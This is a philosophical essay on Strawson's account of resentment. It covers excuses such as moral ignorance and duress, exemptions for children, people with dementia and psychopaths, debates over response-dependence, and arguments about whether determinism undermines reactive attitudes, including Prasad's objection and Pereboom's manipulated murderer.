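This reply saves the account by counting memory and attention as part of regard, which brings the account closer to Clarke's view. Greenberg would welcome this combination of capacities and regard. In *But What Does that Say About Me?*, he argues that theories based on capacities alone fail to explain why negligence reflects badly on a person, and that a theory of responsibility also needs a condition about quality of will.

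### The person raised to think cruelty is right

Imagine a slave-owner's son who grew up among people who all believed that owners may whip slaves for working slowly. He whips a man for this, without anger, because he thinks it is his duty, and he would stop if he thought it was wrong. "He didn't know" is true of him, as it was of the hiker who stepped on the groundsheet.

This looks like a dilemma for Strawson. If the son's good conscience means he has no ill will, the man he whipped is mistaken to resent him, which is very hard to believe. But if the son shows ill will or disregard, then on Strawson's account he is condemned for a belief that he absorbed as a child and that nobody around him questioned.

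The hiker did not know that she was hurting anyone, whereas the son knows exactly how much pain he is causing but fails to see that this man's pain matters as much as his own would. That failure is itself disregard, however sincere he is. To resent him is to see him as disregarding his victim, so resentment fits his case.

It may still seem unfair to blame him. In *Inabilites, Excuses and Exemptions*, Botting (2015) discusses the slave-owner and rejects the common view that he is to blame for the whipping only if he is also to blame for not knowing better. Botting accepts that moral knowledge matters when we evaluate a person, but denies that it settles whether the person is responsible for acts of this kind. Someone who explains resentment by quality of will can agree, since explaining how the son came to disregard slaves does not show that he had any regard for them. His upbringing might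 bear instead on whether others can hold him to the ordinary demand at all.

Moral ignorance does sometimes excuse, however. A mother in nineteenth-century China might have bound her daughter's feet because she believed the girl would otherwise never marry and end up destitute. The practice was cruel and she hurt her daughter badly, but she may have been distressed by the child's pain throughout. She was mistaken about what was worth that pain, but the mistake left much of her regard for her daughter intact. The daughter therefore has less reason to resent her than the slave has to resent the son.

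### The person who yields to a threat

Gideon Rosen concentrates on cases where a threatened person does not panic. As Baron (2014) describes them in *Culpability, Excuse, and the 'Ill Will' Condition*, the person is clear-headed, knows what she is doing and chooses to act in an awful way. We excuse her even though her action is not justified and we cannot explain the excuse by saying that she acted involuntarily.

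Sliwa's witness could be such a person. She knows that the accused is innocent and that her testimony may send him to prison, but she lies to protect herself. She seems to have given his interests less weight than he could demand. If she still has an excuse, Strawson cannot explain it by saying that she had all the regard she owed him.

The best reply is that the demand for regard has limits. Strawson speaks of a "reasonable degree" of goodwill, and his optimist excuses people when any other choice would be "too much to expect of any man". A person can have a decent regard for a stranger without being willing to suffer terribly for him. The threat also changes what the accused can conclude from her lie. Had she lied for fifty pounds, he could conclude that his freedom was worth less to her than that. Because she lied under a serious threat, he can conclude only that she wasn't prepared to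 face it for his sake.

The problem of collapse returns here. If resisting was too much to expect of her, it is unclear why lying was wrong. The answer has to be that a person can be obliged to do something even when others are not entitled to resent her for failing to do it. The accused had a right that nobody testify falsely against him, and he kept that right even though the police had frightened the witness. She therefore owes him an apology, and a retraction as soon as it is safe to make one.

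The reply also explains why the excuse comes in degrees. The accused may have no reason to resent her if the police threatened her with torture, but he has almost as much reason as if they had made no threat if they threatened her only with a parking fine. In Sliwa's version the threats fall between these, so he can reasonably resent her a little and the police a great deal.

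## Exemptions: seeing someone as outside the reach of resentment

The witness who lied under threat had at least a partial excuse, but the man she harmed could still argue with her, reproach her and accept her apology. Even these responses may be inappropriate when Strawson's second group of pleas applies. These pleas, which commentators call exemptions, include "He wasn't himself", "He's only a child" and, in the language of 1962, "He's a hopeless schizophrenic".

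Suppose a man with advanced dementia slaps his daughter while she is helping him into his coat. He meant to hit her, nobody pushed him and he had no good reason, so none of the usual excuses applies. Once the shock has passed, she may still not resent him, because she no longer expects from him what she would expect from another adult. If he calls her an angel an hour later, she may be touched, but she probably won't feel that he has made up for the slap. An excuse would have changed how she saw the slap, whereas his illness changes how she sees him, and so affects the whole range of her reactive attitudes towards him.

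### People who are not themselves

In the first subgroup of exemptions, the agent is normal but his circumstances are not. For example, he has been under great strain, or he is acting on a post-hypnotic suggestion. Strawson takes the phrase "He wasn't himself" seriously, though he finds it "logically comic". Other people normally deal with the man under ordinary stress, so when he behaves badly under extraordinary stress, they resent him less than if he had done the same under ordinary stress, or not at all. Strawson then sets this subgroup aside as far less important than the second.

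His two examples don't obviously belong together. If a hypnotist makes a guest insult his host, the insult shows nothing about the guest's attitude, and the plea that he was hypnotised works much like "He was pushed". But if a mother whose child is in intensive care snaps at a nurse, the words are her own, and she would understand a complaint about them. The nurse discounts them because they are poor evidence of how the mother regards her. That is close to an excuse, and Sliwa treats the bad temper of the father who hasn't slept as one.

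Alvarez (2021), in *P. F. Strawson, Moral Theories and 'The Problem of Blame'*, reads the subgroup more narrowly, as covering circumstances so extreme that they "as good as deprived" someone of the capacity for ordinary relationships at the time. On this reading, a bad night would excuse someone, while a breakdown might exempt them for as long as it lasted.

### The objective attitude

In the second subgroup, the circumstances may be normal but the agent is psychologically abnormal or morally undeveloped. Strawson mentions young children, people with severe delusions, people who act compulsively and people whose early lives were "peculiarly unfortunate". He says that when we see someone this way, we tend to shift from the participant attitude, in which we engage with them as a party to a relationship, to what he calls the objective attitude. To take the objective attitude is to see a person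 as someone to manage, treat, train or understand, or perhaps to avoid.

The objective attitude excludes resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, anger and the kind of love that two adults feel for each other. It need not be cold. Strawson allows it to include fear, repulsion, pity and some kinds of love, and the daughter in the example may love her father as much as ever. "Objective" here does not mean accurate or impartial. An impartial judge can still feel indignant at what a defendant did, and a hospital manager can take the objective attitude towards a patient about whom she is completely wrong.

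The objective attitude also limits what people can do together. Strawson says that someone whose attitude is wholly objective can fight another person but not quarrel with him, and can negotiate with him but not reason with him. He can at most pretend to quarrel or reason. For example, a father who offers his two-year-old a biscuit for putting her shoes on is negotiating, because he is offering something she wants. To reason with her, he would have to give her a reason, such as that her brother will be late for school, and expect her to weigh it.

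When we resent someone, by contrast, we still treat him as a member of the moral community. Strawson says that in indignation we withdraw some of our goodwill from an offender because we continue to see him as a member who has broken the community's demands. This is why exempting someone can insult him. A sixteen-year-old boy who has said something cruel to his mother may prefer her anger to hearing her tell a friend that it's just his age.

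People can also take the objective attitude towards normal adults. Strawson gives three motives: refuge from "the strains of involvement", policy and intellectual curiosity. A woman whose mother-in-law criticises everything in her house might get through Christmas by observing her as a naturalist would. A salesman might study a difficult client to find out which compliments make him sign. Neither believes that the other person lacks any capacity. Strawson thinks that people normally cannot do this for long or completely.

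Strawson offers no evidence for this limit, and it seems too strict for distant relationships. A con artist may spend his whole career seeing his victims only as sources of money. The claim is much more plausible for people who live together, or for someone trying to see everybody this way at once. Strawson also tentatively suggests that indignation is easier to set aside than personal resentment, although there are fewer reasons to do so because a bystander has no involvement to escape.

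Strawson concedes that his opposition between the two attitudes is crude, and he describes cases that straddle them. A psychoanalyst, for example, suspends some of his ordinary reactions to a patient in order to make the suspension unnecessary. Strawson calls this "half-suspension", a phrase Carty (2025) highlights in *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*. Bennett had connected the objective attitude with trying to find out how someone works, but admitted that he saw no conflict between this and a reactive attitude, since a therapist studies her patient and still treats him as a person who needs help. Bennett is right that the two are compatible, since a man can wonder why his friend is always late and still be annoyed with her. We take the objective attitude when we explain what someone did instead of holding it against them.

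### Resentment as moral address

Strawson says someone might be exempt because his picture of reality is pure fantasy, because his behaviour makes sense only in terms of unconscious purposes, or because he wholly lacks a moral sense and so never feels guilt or obligation. He describes such people as "incapacitated in some or all respects for ordinary inter-personal relationships", but this describes the result and leaves open which capacity is missing. A painfully shy man may be incapable of most ordinary relationships, but his neighbour can still resent him for poisoning her cat.

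Watson (1987), in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil*, explains exemptions by treating resentment as a form of moral address, in which we demand regard from the person we resent. A demand makes sense only if its target can understand it, so people who can't are exempt. When a toddler bites another child, that child's mother can't sensibly say "How could you?" to the toddler. He may know that biting gets him carried out of the room, but he doesn't yet grasp that the other child's pain was a reason not to bite, so he can't understand the complaint.

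One objection to Watson's proposal is that people resent those they can never address. A widow may resent her husband for debts she discovers after his funeral. The proposal can survive this if it requires only that the target was able to understand the demand, not that the message reaches them. The target needs to have had this ability at the time of the wrong. Suppose a man cheats his business partner and develops severe dementia ten years later. The partner can no longer usefully reproach him, but the resentment still fits what he did, because he could understand the demand when he violated it.

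The proposal does not fit the mother at the hospital well, since she could understand the nurse's complaint at once. This is another reason to treat ordinary strain as an excuse rather than an exemption.

### Robert Harris

Watson tests the idea on a real murderer, Robert Harris. In 1978 Harris and his brother took a car from two sixteen-year-old boys to use in a bank robbery in San Diego. Harris shot both boys dead and later ate their unfinished hamburgers. He seemed to feel no remorse, and resentment and indignation appear to fit him as well as they fit anyone.

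But Harris seems to have rejected every moral demand anyone could have made of him. If moral address required a target who shares some basic commitments, or with whom dialogue has a real chance, Harris would be exempt because of how evil he was. A petty thief who felt bad about stealing would be more responsible than Harris. Robert H. Wallace (a different philosopher from R. Jay Wallace) regards this consequence as a reductio of Strawson's view, and *Moral Responsibility and Evil* describes the general difficulty as a paradox. The more extreme the evil, the more people want to blame the perpetrator and the more they doubt he is sane enough to be responsible.

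The best solution is to require that a responsible person understand moral demands, but not that he agree with them. One man may understand the demand in "You had no right to do that" and refuse it with a laugh. To another, the words may be like a rule in a game he has never seen played. Harris can be both evil and responsible if he is like the first man. However, it is hard to establish that someone understands a reason if he never acts on it.

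Watson then describes Harris's childhood. His father beat him, his mother came to reject him, and he entered a youth prison at fourteen. Many readers who had felt only horror now also feel pity, and their anger wavers. Strawson's phrase about unfortunate formative circumstances suggests that Harris's history might exempt him, but it doesn't explain why. Plenty of people with brutal childhoods understand moral demands very well. On the address account, Harris's history matters only if it destroyed or stunted his ability to understand what he owed other people.

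Watson thinks that Harris's history also troubles readers by suggesting that they might have turned out the same. Robert H. Wallace develops this worry. Everyone's actions have some history that explains them, so we could feel the same conflict between pity and blame about anyone. And if we too might have been evil with a history like Harris's, our standing to blame him seems weaker.

Having the standing to blame someone is different from the blame being fitting, though. A man who knows he would have taken the same bribe is in a poor position to lecture a corrupt official, but the official is just as corrupt. Similarly, the thought that one might have become Harris is a reason for humility, but it doesn't show that he had any regard for the two boys, and their parents' anger would not be a mistake. The slave-owner's son, too, is exempt only if his upbringing left him unable to understand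 the claim that the man he whipped had on him.

### Psychopaths

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose main features include shallow emotions, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy and remorse. Strawson doesn't discuss it by name. The nearest case in the lecture is the person "wholly lacking, as we say, in moral sense". Strawson thinks people tend to take the objective attitude towards such a person.

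A man marries a lonely woman for her savings, empties her account and feels nothing when she finds out. He hid what he was doing because he knew she would call it wrong. He fully understood the moral demand he violated, if understanding it only means knowing what others expect and predicting their anger. But if it means being able to see her loss as a reason not to take the money, and he never could, then the demand was meaningless to him.

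The quality-of-will account seems to give the opposite verdict here from the moral address account. The husband gave his wife's interests no weight, which is exactly the disregard we attribute to people when we resent them. A defender of the address account can answer that a crocodile also gives no weight to a swimmer's interests, but does not show her disregard, because it is incapable of regard. This comparison is too generous to the husband because, unlike a crocodile, he knew that his wife had plans and fears of her own and used that knowledge against her.

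*Moral Responsibility and Evil* adapts a distinction from Watson that helps with such people. It gives responsibility "two faces", attributability and answerability. An action is attributable to someone if it expresses who he is, and he is answerable for it if others can call on him to account for it. The fraud is certainly attributable to the husband, so his wife can call him cruel and mean it as a criticism rather than a diagnosis. Whether he is answerable depends on how much he could understand. If he lacked moral understanding altogether, her demand for remorse, though natural, has no proper target. Few real people are likely to lack it altogether, and the diagnosis alone does not settle how much any particular person can grasp.

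### Children

Children acquire moral understanding gradually, so a rule that either exempts a person or holds him fully responsible suits them badly. Strawson says that parents can take neither the objective nor the participant attitude towards young children "in a pure or unqualified form". Their treatment of a child is a compromise between the two that shifts towards the participant attitude over the years. He adds that punishing a child is both like and unlike punishing an adult.

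Suppose a girl breaks her brother's model aeroplane on purpose. If she is two, her parents move the aeroplane out of reach. If she is five, they tell her it was unkind and make her say sorry, though they suspect she mostly regrets being punished. If she is twelve, her brother is properly angry with her, and she knows why. Strawson describes the intermediate stage as a rehearsal that gradually turns into a true performance.

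This is awkward for a strict version of the address account, because the parents put a moral demand to the five-year-old before she fully understands it, and she comes to understand it largely because they do so. They speak to her as if she were slightly more responsible than she is, and they moderate their anger because they know she isn't there yet. Carty notes that a patient in therapy is different. The therapist is detached only about particular parts of the patient's behaviour, and she needs to treat him as a responsible agent to help him change them.

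### Which comes first, being responsible or being a fitting target?

Many philosophers take a theory of responsibility from Strawson's lecture. They begin from what Carty calls Strawson's Thesis, that someone is morally responsible for a wrong act if and only if he is an appropriate target of reactive attitudes for it. People who accept the thesis can disagree about which half explains the other. On a response-independent view, resentment is appropriate because the person is responsible, and he is responsible because he meets conditions such as knowledge and control. On a response-dependent view, which many commentators attribute to Strawson, he is responsible because resentment is appropriate.

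David Shoemaker, who defends a response-dependent view, compares being blameworthy with being funny. He argues that a joke is funny because it merits amusement, and that nobody could list what funny things have in common without mentioning amusement. Likewise, he thinks a person is blameworthy because he merits anger. Something merits a response, in this sense, if it is a fitting object of that response, so an audience can laugh at something that isn't funny.

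Critics of the view have asked where the standard of merit comes from. If a village resented people with Tourette's syndrome for their outbursts, and the village's own practice decided when resentment is appropriate, those people would be responsible for their outbursts, which is absurd. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza raised an objection of this kind in 1993, arguing that people can hold someone responsible who is not responsible.

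Alvarez doubts that Strawson held a response-dependent theory. He aimed to reconcile the optimist and the pessimist, and describing how people hold one another responsible does not commit him to saying that this practice makes them responsible. She thinks he regarded freedom, agency, responsibility, excuses and the reactive attitudes as concepts that help explain one another, none of which is basic. She also points out that, on his account, whether resentment is warranted depends on facts about a person's capacities and circumstances, and these facts do not depend on anyone's resentment. The villagers are therefore wrong about what their neighbours can control.

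De Mesel's conclusion is more qualified. He separates the question of when the concept of responsibility applies from the question of why people have it. In the 1990s Strawson answered the first with a list of conditions, among them that the agent knew what he was doing. The list does not mention the reactive attitudes, so in that sense his account is response-independent. But De Mesel takes Strawson's answer to the second to be that people care about the quality of one another's wills and express this concern in reactive attitudes. If a full account of responsibility must explain why people have the concept, Strawson's account is response-dependent.

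This division of labour is convincing because it lets the neighbours' lack of control explain why they are not responsible, and the concern for quality of will explain why control matters. A purely response-dependent theory has trouble with the first explanation. When someone says "She isn't responsible, because she didn't know", the ignorance seems to explain why she isn't responsible, and it seems to follow that she doesn't merit anger.

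In 2022, Shawn Wang raised a further problem for response-dependence, based on degrees of responsibility, which Carty tries to solve. Wang imagines that Henry and Heru both steal from Ann, but Heru is very slightly less capable of moral understanding and therefore very slightly less responsible. Ann's emotions are too coarse to register such a small difference. Facts about responsibility therefore appear to be finer-grained than facts about appropriate resentment, and so cannot depend on them.

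Carty replies that emotions can vary more finely than Wang supposes, because their components, such as attention, bodily feeling and the tendency to act, vary by small degrees. He cites research that links small differences in the tendency to act on fear to the size, speed and distance of a threat. He argues that parents likewise make many small adjustments in how much a growing child's quality of will concerns them. He therefore restates the thesis to say that a person is blameworthy to the degree that, and because, he is an appropriate target of reactive attitudes.

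The evidence about fear supports this only indirectly, because a finely graded readiness to run from a bear does not show that resentment is as finely graded. Carty claims only that reactive attitudes can sometimes track such differences, which could be true of parents. A response-dependent theorist could also reply that the fitting amount of resentment may be more exact than any amount Ann can feel. But something has to determine that amount. The obvious candidate is the difference in capacity between Heru and Henry, and accepting it would concede most of the response-independent view.

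### Resentment in the service of power

Resentment can also go wrong when people are right about someone's capacities, unlike in the village example. In *Down Girl* (2017), the philosopher Kate Manne describes misogyny as a system that polices women who fail to give men the attention, care and deference that a patriarchal society tells men they are owed. A man may resent a colleague because she won't listen to his troubles or laugh at his jokes. He sees her as a person who has let him down, not as an object or as mentally incapable, and she understands what he demands of her. Manne's account suggests that reactive attitudes can enforce a hierarchy as effectively as they enforce morality, and that the participant attitude does not prevent this.

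A defender of Strawson can reply that the man, like the boss who threw plates at the wall, is wrong about what he can demand, since his colleague doesn't owe him laughter. Strawson leaves "endless room" for such criticism within the framework of reactive attitudes. Alvarez recalls that Strawson also warned that these practices are especially prone to self-deception and unconscious sadism.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because it needs a standard for legitimate demands, and Strawson says little about that. If nearly everyone in a society thinks that women owe men deference, a critic can't simply point to the society's expectations, but she can appeal to the general demand for regard. Strawson says that this demand covers everyone on whose behalf people can feel indignation, which is, "as we now think", all human beings. His wording implies that people once applied it to fewer. A man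 who demands deference from women and offers them none then has difficulty, like the moral solipsist, saying what entitles him to it.

Power also affects who gets an exemption. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) discusses objections to Strawson's exclusion of people he calls insane or mentally disordered. Jules Holroyd, one of the critics it presents, argues that an account which makes responsibility depend on existing practices is poorly suited to accommodating the standpoints of neurodivergent people. Those practices may have been built without them. De Mesel notes that Strawson avoided the language of normality and abnormality in his later work, but changing the wording doesn't answer the objection.

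Alvarez's reading partly does, since it allows a whole community to be mistaken about what a group of people can understand. But this mistake is unusually hard to correct. Suppose a woman with schizophrenia is angry because her doctor discussed her treatment with her brother and never asked her. If the doctor takes the objective attitude, he may record her anger as a symptom and adjust her medication. Her complaint is good evidence that she understands what people owe one another, but he will notice this only if he listens to it as a complaint.

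## Whether determinism would give a reason to stop resenting

Suppose the woman whose friend slept through the morning of her interview becomes convinced that determinism is true. She now believes that causes from before either of them was born fixed his decision to switch off his phone. Strawson asks whether such a belief would, or should, lead people to give up resentment and the other reactive attitudes. The first question is about human psychology, but the second is about reasons, and Strawson's critics often complain that he answers it with psychology.

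Strawson needs to know only that, if determinism is true, earlier causes fix all behaviour in the same sense, whether it is kind or cruel, sane or deluded. He can therefore ask whether any of the usual reasons for dropping resentment would apply to everyone if determinism were true.

### Excusing or exempting everyone

Strawson's first argument has three premises:

- Resentment is out of place if the offender has an excuse or is exempt.
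- Determinism does not imply that everyone who injures someone has an excuse.
- Determinism does not imply that everyone is exempt.

He concludes that determinism does not make resentment out of place.

If everyone who ever hurt anyone had an excuse, nobody would ever have acted from malice or contempt. Strawson calls this "the reign of universal goodwill". Determinism doesn't imply it, because people can act from spite even if their spite has causes.

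The premise about exemptions rests on logic. People exempt from resentment those they see as abnormal or immature, and no consistent theory can imply that everyone is abnormal, just as none can imply that everyone is taller than average.

Strawson also looks at why people now exempt anyone from resentment. A girl becomes more responsible between the ages of two and twelve. If her parents had exempted her at two because causes fixed her behaviour, they would have to think that she was gradually escaping from causation, which he calls "grotesque". Similarly, a psychoanalyst has less need to suspend her ordinary reactions once her patient acts from conscious purposes instead of unconscious ones. If determinism is true, causes fix the patient's behaviour after the treatment as much as before it, so that cannot be why she exempted him.

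These examples show that people do not currently exempt anyone on the ground that determinism is true. But the truth of determinism could still be a good reason to exempt people, one that they have overlooked.

### Prasad's objection

Rajendra Prasad raised this possibility in a 1995 essay on the lecture, which De Mesel sets out in detail. Prasad calls excuses and exemptions "inhibitors" of reactive attitudes. He is willing to grant that determinism implies none of them, but he objects to the inference drawn from this.

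Strawson's premises are that an inhibitor makes resentment inappropriate, and that determinism does not imply that any inhibitor is present. It doesn't follow that resentment is appropriate if determinism is true, because determinism might make it inappropriate by itself. Similarly, fog and strikes both ground aeroplanes, and a cloud of volcanic ash causes neither, but it doesn't follow that aeroplanes can fly when there is ash.

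The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that only the listed inhibitors can make resentment inappropriate. But determinism is not on the list, so accepting this premise already means accepting that determinism cannot make resentment inappropriate, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Prasad concludes that the argument either is invalid or begs the question.

Strawson accepted this, writing in his published reply that Prasad had shown it "conclusively". De Mesel knows of no other place where Strawson took back an argument or claim from the lecture. Strawson went on to list some ordinary conditions for acting freely, and found that none of them required determinism to be false.

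The argument can still serve as a challenge to the incompatibilist. The pleas that people accept show either that an injury expressed no ill will or that the offender should not be held to the ordinary demand for regard. Determinism shows neither, so anyone who thinks it undermines resentment must explain how. This is a much weaker claim than Strawson made in 1962, because it allows that such an explanation might exist.

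John Martin Fischer disputes a different premise. He points out that "He couldn't help it" is one of Strawson's own pleas, and that determinism might make it true of everyone. Whether determinism would do so depends on what the plea means.

### Being unusual and being incapacitated

Paul Russell objects to the claim that abnormality cannot be universal, arguing in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments* that Strawson confuses being unusual with lacking a capacity. If everyone went blind, blindness would no longer be abnormal, but nobody would be able to see. Similarly, if determinism deprived everyone of a capacity needed to be a fitting target of resentment, nobody would be a fitting target, even though they could not all be abnormal.

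The answer then depends on which capacities matter, and Russell finds only scattered remarks about this in the lecture. Strawson mentions a sense of reality, an ability to reason with others, a moral sense and conscious purposes. A sceptic can agree with him that libertarian freedom makes no sense and still think these capacities are not enough to justify resentment.

Hieronymi defends Strawson on this point. In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020), she starts from the observation that he twice accuses his opponent of some kind of contradiction. This charge would be surprising if his argument were purely psychological, that people are incapable of giving up their reactive attitudes. She restates her reconstruction of the argument in *Strawson's Ethical Naturalism* (2024). On this reconstruction, people who are exempt are incapable of "ordinary" relationships, where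 "ordinary" means statistically ordinary.

Hieronymi argues against a sceptic who starts from someone people already exempt from resentment, such as a man with a disorder of impulse control. The sceptic says they exempt him because his behaviour has a physiological cause, or a source outside him, and that if determinism is true, the same goes for everybody. Hieronymi thinks people instead exempt him because his disorder leaves him incapable of relating to others in the ordinary way. This reason could not apply to everybody, she argues, because it is impossible for everyone to be an outlier.

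To show what would happen if a limitation became universal, she imagines a society whose members naturally have only as much memory, attention and self-control as people now have when they are fairly drunk. They would expect less of each other instead of constantly exempting each other, so an outburst at dinner or a forgotten request would no longer count as disrespect. On her reading, the demand for regard adjusts to what people can ordinarily manage, so a limitation that everyone shares changes what is demanded but does not remove the demand.

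This answer is good if the limitation everyone shares is one of degree, but weaker if determinism removes something without which no demand makes sense. Hieronymi replies that exempting everyone would mean dropping all demands and leaving the human form of social life, which people could not have a reason to do. But the sceptic claims to have such a reason. To answer the sceptic, Hieronymi has to rely on Strawson's claim that the framework as a whole is not open to justification, rather than on statistics.

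Hieronymi's reading is also open to the objection that it is relativist. If standards fall to match ordinary behaviour, contempt for a group might stop being disrespectful once it became common enough. She answers that people can criticise their society's usual standards by appealing to ideals such as equality. Conduct that is respectful by the usual standards can still be disrespectful by the standards that equality would require.

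But an incompatibilist can have ideals too. He might hold that people should not face hostility for actions unless they were the ultimate source of them, and criticise existing practice for falling short of that ideal. Heyndels, in *Excuses, Exemptions, and the Challenges to Social Naturalism*, comes close to this when he suggests that incompatibilism is rooted in a desire, present in moral practice itself, to go beyond that practice's current standards. If so, Hieronymi's answer to relativism allows the incompatibilist to renew his objection to existing practice.

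One can reply to Russell more directly by specifying the capacities. Wallace names two, the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to control one's behaviour in light of them. As Russell explains, Wallace thinks determinism may deprive people of genuine alternatives but not of these powers. The man who stayed in bed understood what he owed his friend and was able to act on it. An incompatibilist may still say that the man needed more than this, but can no longer complain that the account leaves the relevant capacities unspecified.

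### Attitudes that people cannot give up

Strawson admits that his remark about universal abnormality may seem too facile. People can sometimes take the objective attitude towards normal adults as well, and determinism might be a reason to take it towards everyone all the time. His second argument is meant to rule this out:

- To give up the reactive attitudes altogether, people would have to take the objective attitude towards everyone, always.
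- This would end personal relationships as people normally understand them.
- Human beings are too deeply committed to such relationships for a theoretical belief to have this effect.

Strawson concludes that it is "practically inconceivable" that belief in determinism would end the reactive attitudes. He adds that it would be even harder to imagine people who still resented injuries done to them but no longer felt any indignation about injuries done to others.

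Strawson doesn't claim that giving up resentment and the other reactive attitudes is logically impossible. Near the end of the lecture, he discusses the growth of psychology and the social sciences, and allows that understanding these attitudes better might conceivably make them disappear. Then, he says, "the dreams of some philosophers will be realized". His argument is therefore a confident prediction that accepting determinism would not end these attitudes. The prediction is probably correct, since many people have believed in determinism and do not seem to have stopped resenting others.

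Even if people could not give up resentment, that would not settle whether it would be fitting. Watson, whom Heyndels quotes, responds to the claim that they couldn't with "So what if it's true?" Someone standing on a tower's glass floor may be unable to stop feeling afraid, although she knows that the floor would hold a lorry. Her fear doesn't fit, because she knows the floor is safe. If determinism is true, resentment might also be unavoidable without being fitting. Hieronymi calls this the "crucial objection", and she agrees that the depth of people's commitment to their relationships does not answer it.

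Russell makes the objection more precise by distinguishing a proneness to reactive attitudes from particular instances of them. It would be odd to ask people to justify being prone to fear, but they can ask whether a particular fear fits its object. Strawson treats resentment the same way when he discusses excuses. A sceptic can therefore argue that no instance is justified without challenging the proneness. Russell asks readers to imagine discovering that hidden controllers have manipulated or conditioned everyone. People would still be prone to resentment, but this would not show that any of their resentment of one another was justified.

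Russell also doubts that people would go on feeling resentment they had judged inappropriate. The woman on the pavement still felt it an hour after she heard that her friend was in hospital, but it would be strange if she still felt it a year later. Strawson's commitment to relationships may guarantee that people remain capable of resentment, but not that they will keep any resentment they judge inappropriate.

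Another weak point is the premise that people without reactive attitudes would have to take the objective attitude towards everyone. As Russell notes, Wallace, Derk Pereboom and Tamler Sommers have questioned how Strawson connects the two. Wallace defines the reactive attitudes narrowly, so on his account love and friendship could survive without them, and a sceptic need only attack that narrow class.

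### A framework without a foundation

Strawson foresaw the complaint that he had described what people would do and ignored what it would be rational to do. His third argument is a reply to it:

- People justify and criticise particular reactions within a general framework of reactive attitudes.
- They did not choose the framework, which comes with human society.
- It therefore neither needs nor allows a justification from outside.
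- If people could choose whether to keep it, they could choose rationally only by weighing the gains and losses to human life, and the truth of determinism would be irrelevant to that.

In a footnote, Strawson compares the framework to induction, which is reasoning from what people have observed to what they have not. A cook can justify expecting the kettle to boil by pointing to the times it has boiled before. If someone asks why past experience should be a guide to the future, she cannot answer that it always has been, because that would be another induction. David Hume made this problem famous in the eighteenth century. Strawson calls the commitment to induction "non-rational (not irrational)". In his view, people can refine their standards of inductive reasoning, but they never chose to reason inductively and could not stop. He had defended a similar view in *Introduction to Logical Theory*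 (1952). As Heyndels explains, he argued there that it makes sense to justify particular inductive inferences but not induction itself.

The comparison with induction is useful against anyone who thinks resentment is suspect until philosophers derive it from something more basic. By that standard, the cook's expectation about her kettle is suspect too. But without induction, people could not plan anything, whereas a society without resentment is at least easy to describe. Heyndels thinks Hieronymi has understood Strawson correctly here, but he doubts that she will convince incompatibilists that their question is meaningless. He thinks she would need many more examples of demands for justification that turn out to be meaningless.

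Defending the framework also does not by itself defend resentment. Hieronymi holds that a functioning society guarantees only that some system of demands and attitudes exists. She allows that the particular attitudes vary between cultures, and that a special form of disappointment might play the role that resentment plays in our society. If so, someone could propose replacing resentment without questioning the framework, and Strawson's third argument would give no reason to refuse.

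His remark about gains and losses concerns a further question, whether people should keep these attitudes if they had a "god-like choice" about it. He says that determinism would not decide this, and that those who think it would make giving up the attitudes rational have never explained how its falsity would make keeping them rational. This is a fair point against libertarians, who have to explain why an undetermined decision is a better basis for blame. It does not answer a sceptic who thinks that people lack the necessary freedom either way. The losses that a world without resentment would bring are reasons to want the attitude, but they do not show that anyone's resentment is fitting.

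### What resentment does for people

Building on this part of the lecture, McGeer argues in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism* that Strawson never entirely rejected the optimist's appeal to good effects. He accused the optimist of a "one-eyed utilitarianism", which she takes to mean that the optimist's view is incomplete. On her reading, the practice of holding people responsible has two justifications. Viewed from outside, the practice is justified because it regulates behaviour by developing people's moral capacities. Within the practice, a particular reaction is justified because its target merits it and can respond to moral demands.

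McGeer uses friendship to explain how the two fit together. Friendship makes the world better, but someone who calculated the general good before every favour would not be much of a friend. A person who wants the benefits of friendship therefore has good reason not to aim at them directly. They can help a friend move house without a second thought, and reconsider only when something unusual alerts them to a problem, such as a request to help move a body. McGeer takes this example from Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett. In her account, signs that someone is delusional or otherwise incapacitated similarly alert people that resentment may be a mistake.

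The woman's resentment of the man who stayed in bed can do good in this way. When she tells him he let her down, she treats him as someone who could understand this and do better. He may apologise or protest that she is making too much of it, but either way he is answering a moral demand. McGeer thinks people learn to be responsible through such exchanges. Determinism does not threaten this, since it does not stop people from responding to what others say.

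McGeer's interpretation goes further than Strawson's lecture, because she supplies an external justification for the framework and he denies that it permits one. His concession that people may drop punishments that do not work gives her clearer support. Her defence of resentment explains why people should want the practice and gives them a standard for reforming it, which Strawson largely leaves out. It does not show that particular instances of resentment are fitting. For example, a widow's resentment of her dead husband for his secret debts may be fitting even though it will not develop his moral capacities.

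### Pereboom's manipulated murderer

Derk Pereboom argues in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) that people don't deserve blame or praise for an action if causes beyond their control determined it. He describes four versions of a murder in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In each version, Plum acts on his own desires, nobody forces him, and he can understand and respond to moral reasons.

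In the first version, neuroscientists produce Plum's reasoning from moment to moment by remote control. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. In the third, a strict upbringing made him reason that way before he was able to resist it. In the last, Plum is an ordinary man in a world where determinism is true. Pereboom expects readers to agree that the remotely controlled Plum doesn't deserve blame. He argues that no difference between one version and the next is large enough to matter, so the ordinary Plum doesn't deserve blame either. He thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determine what he does in all four versions.

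If Pereboom's argument works, determinism is the kind of independent reason that Prasad said Strawson had failed to exclude. Strawson also cannot dismiss the argument as a demand for justification from outside the practice, because Pereboom begins with a judgement that people make within it, about a man whom others control.

One reply is that Plum is excused only when the neuroscientists control him. Like the hypnotised guest's insult, the remotely controlled murder may express someone else's will, whereas nobody else's will is involved in the ordinary version. Pereboom answers that Plum would still not deserve blame if a machine that nobody designed produced the same reasoning in him. This is a good answer if readers share his judgement about the machine, but that judgement is less secure than the one about the neuroscientists.

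A compatibilist can also work through the cases in reverse, starting with the ordinary Plum, who understood what he was doing to White and placed little value on her life. If the programmed Plum has the same understanding and the same settled contempt for her, perhaps he is a fitting target of resentment too, however he came to be like that. This is plausible for the programmed Plum but much less so for the remotely controlled one, whose reasoning scarcely seems his own. The compatibilist therefore needs a relevant difference between those two, such as whether Plum's reasoning comes from a lasting character that is responsive to other people.

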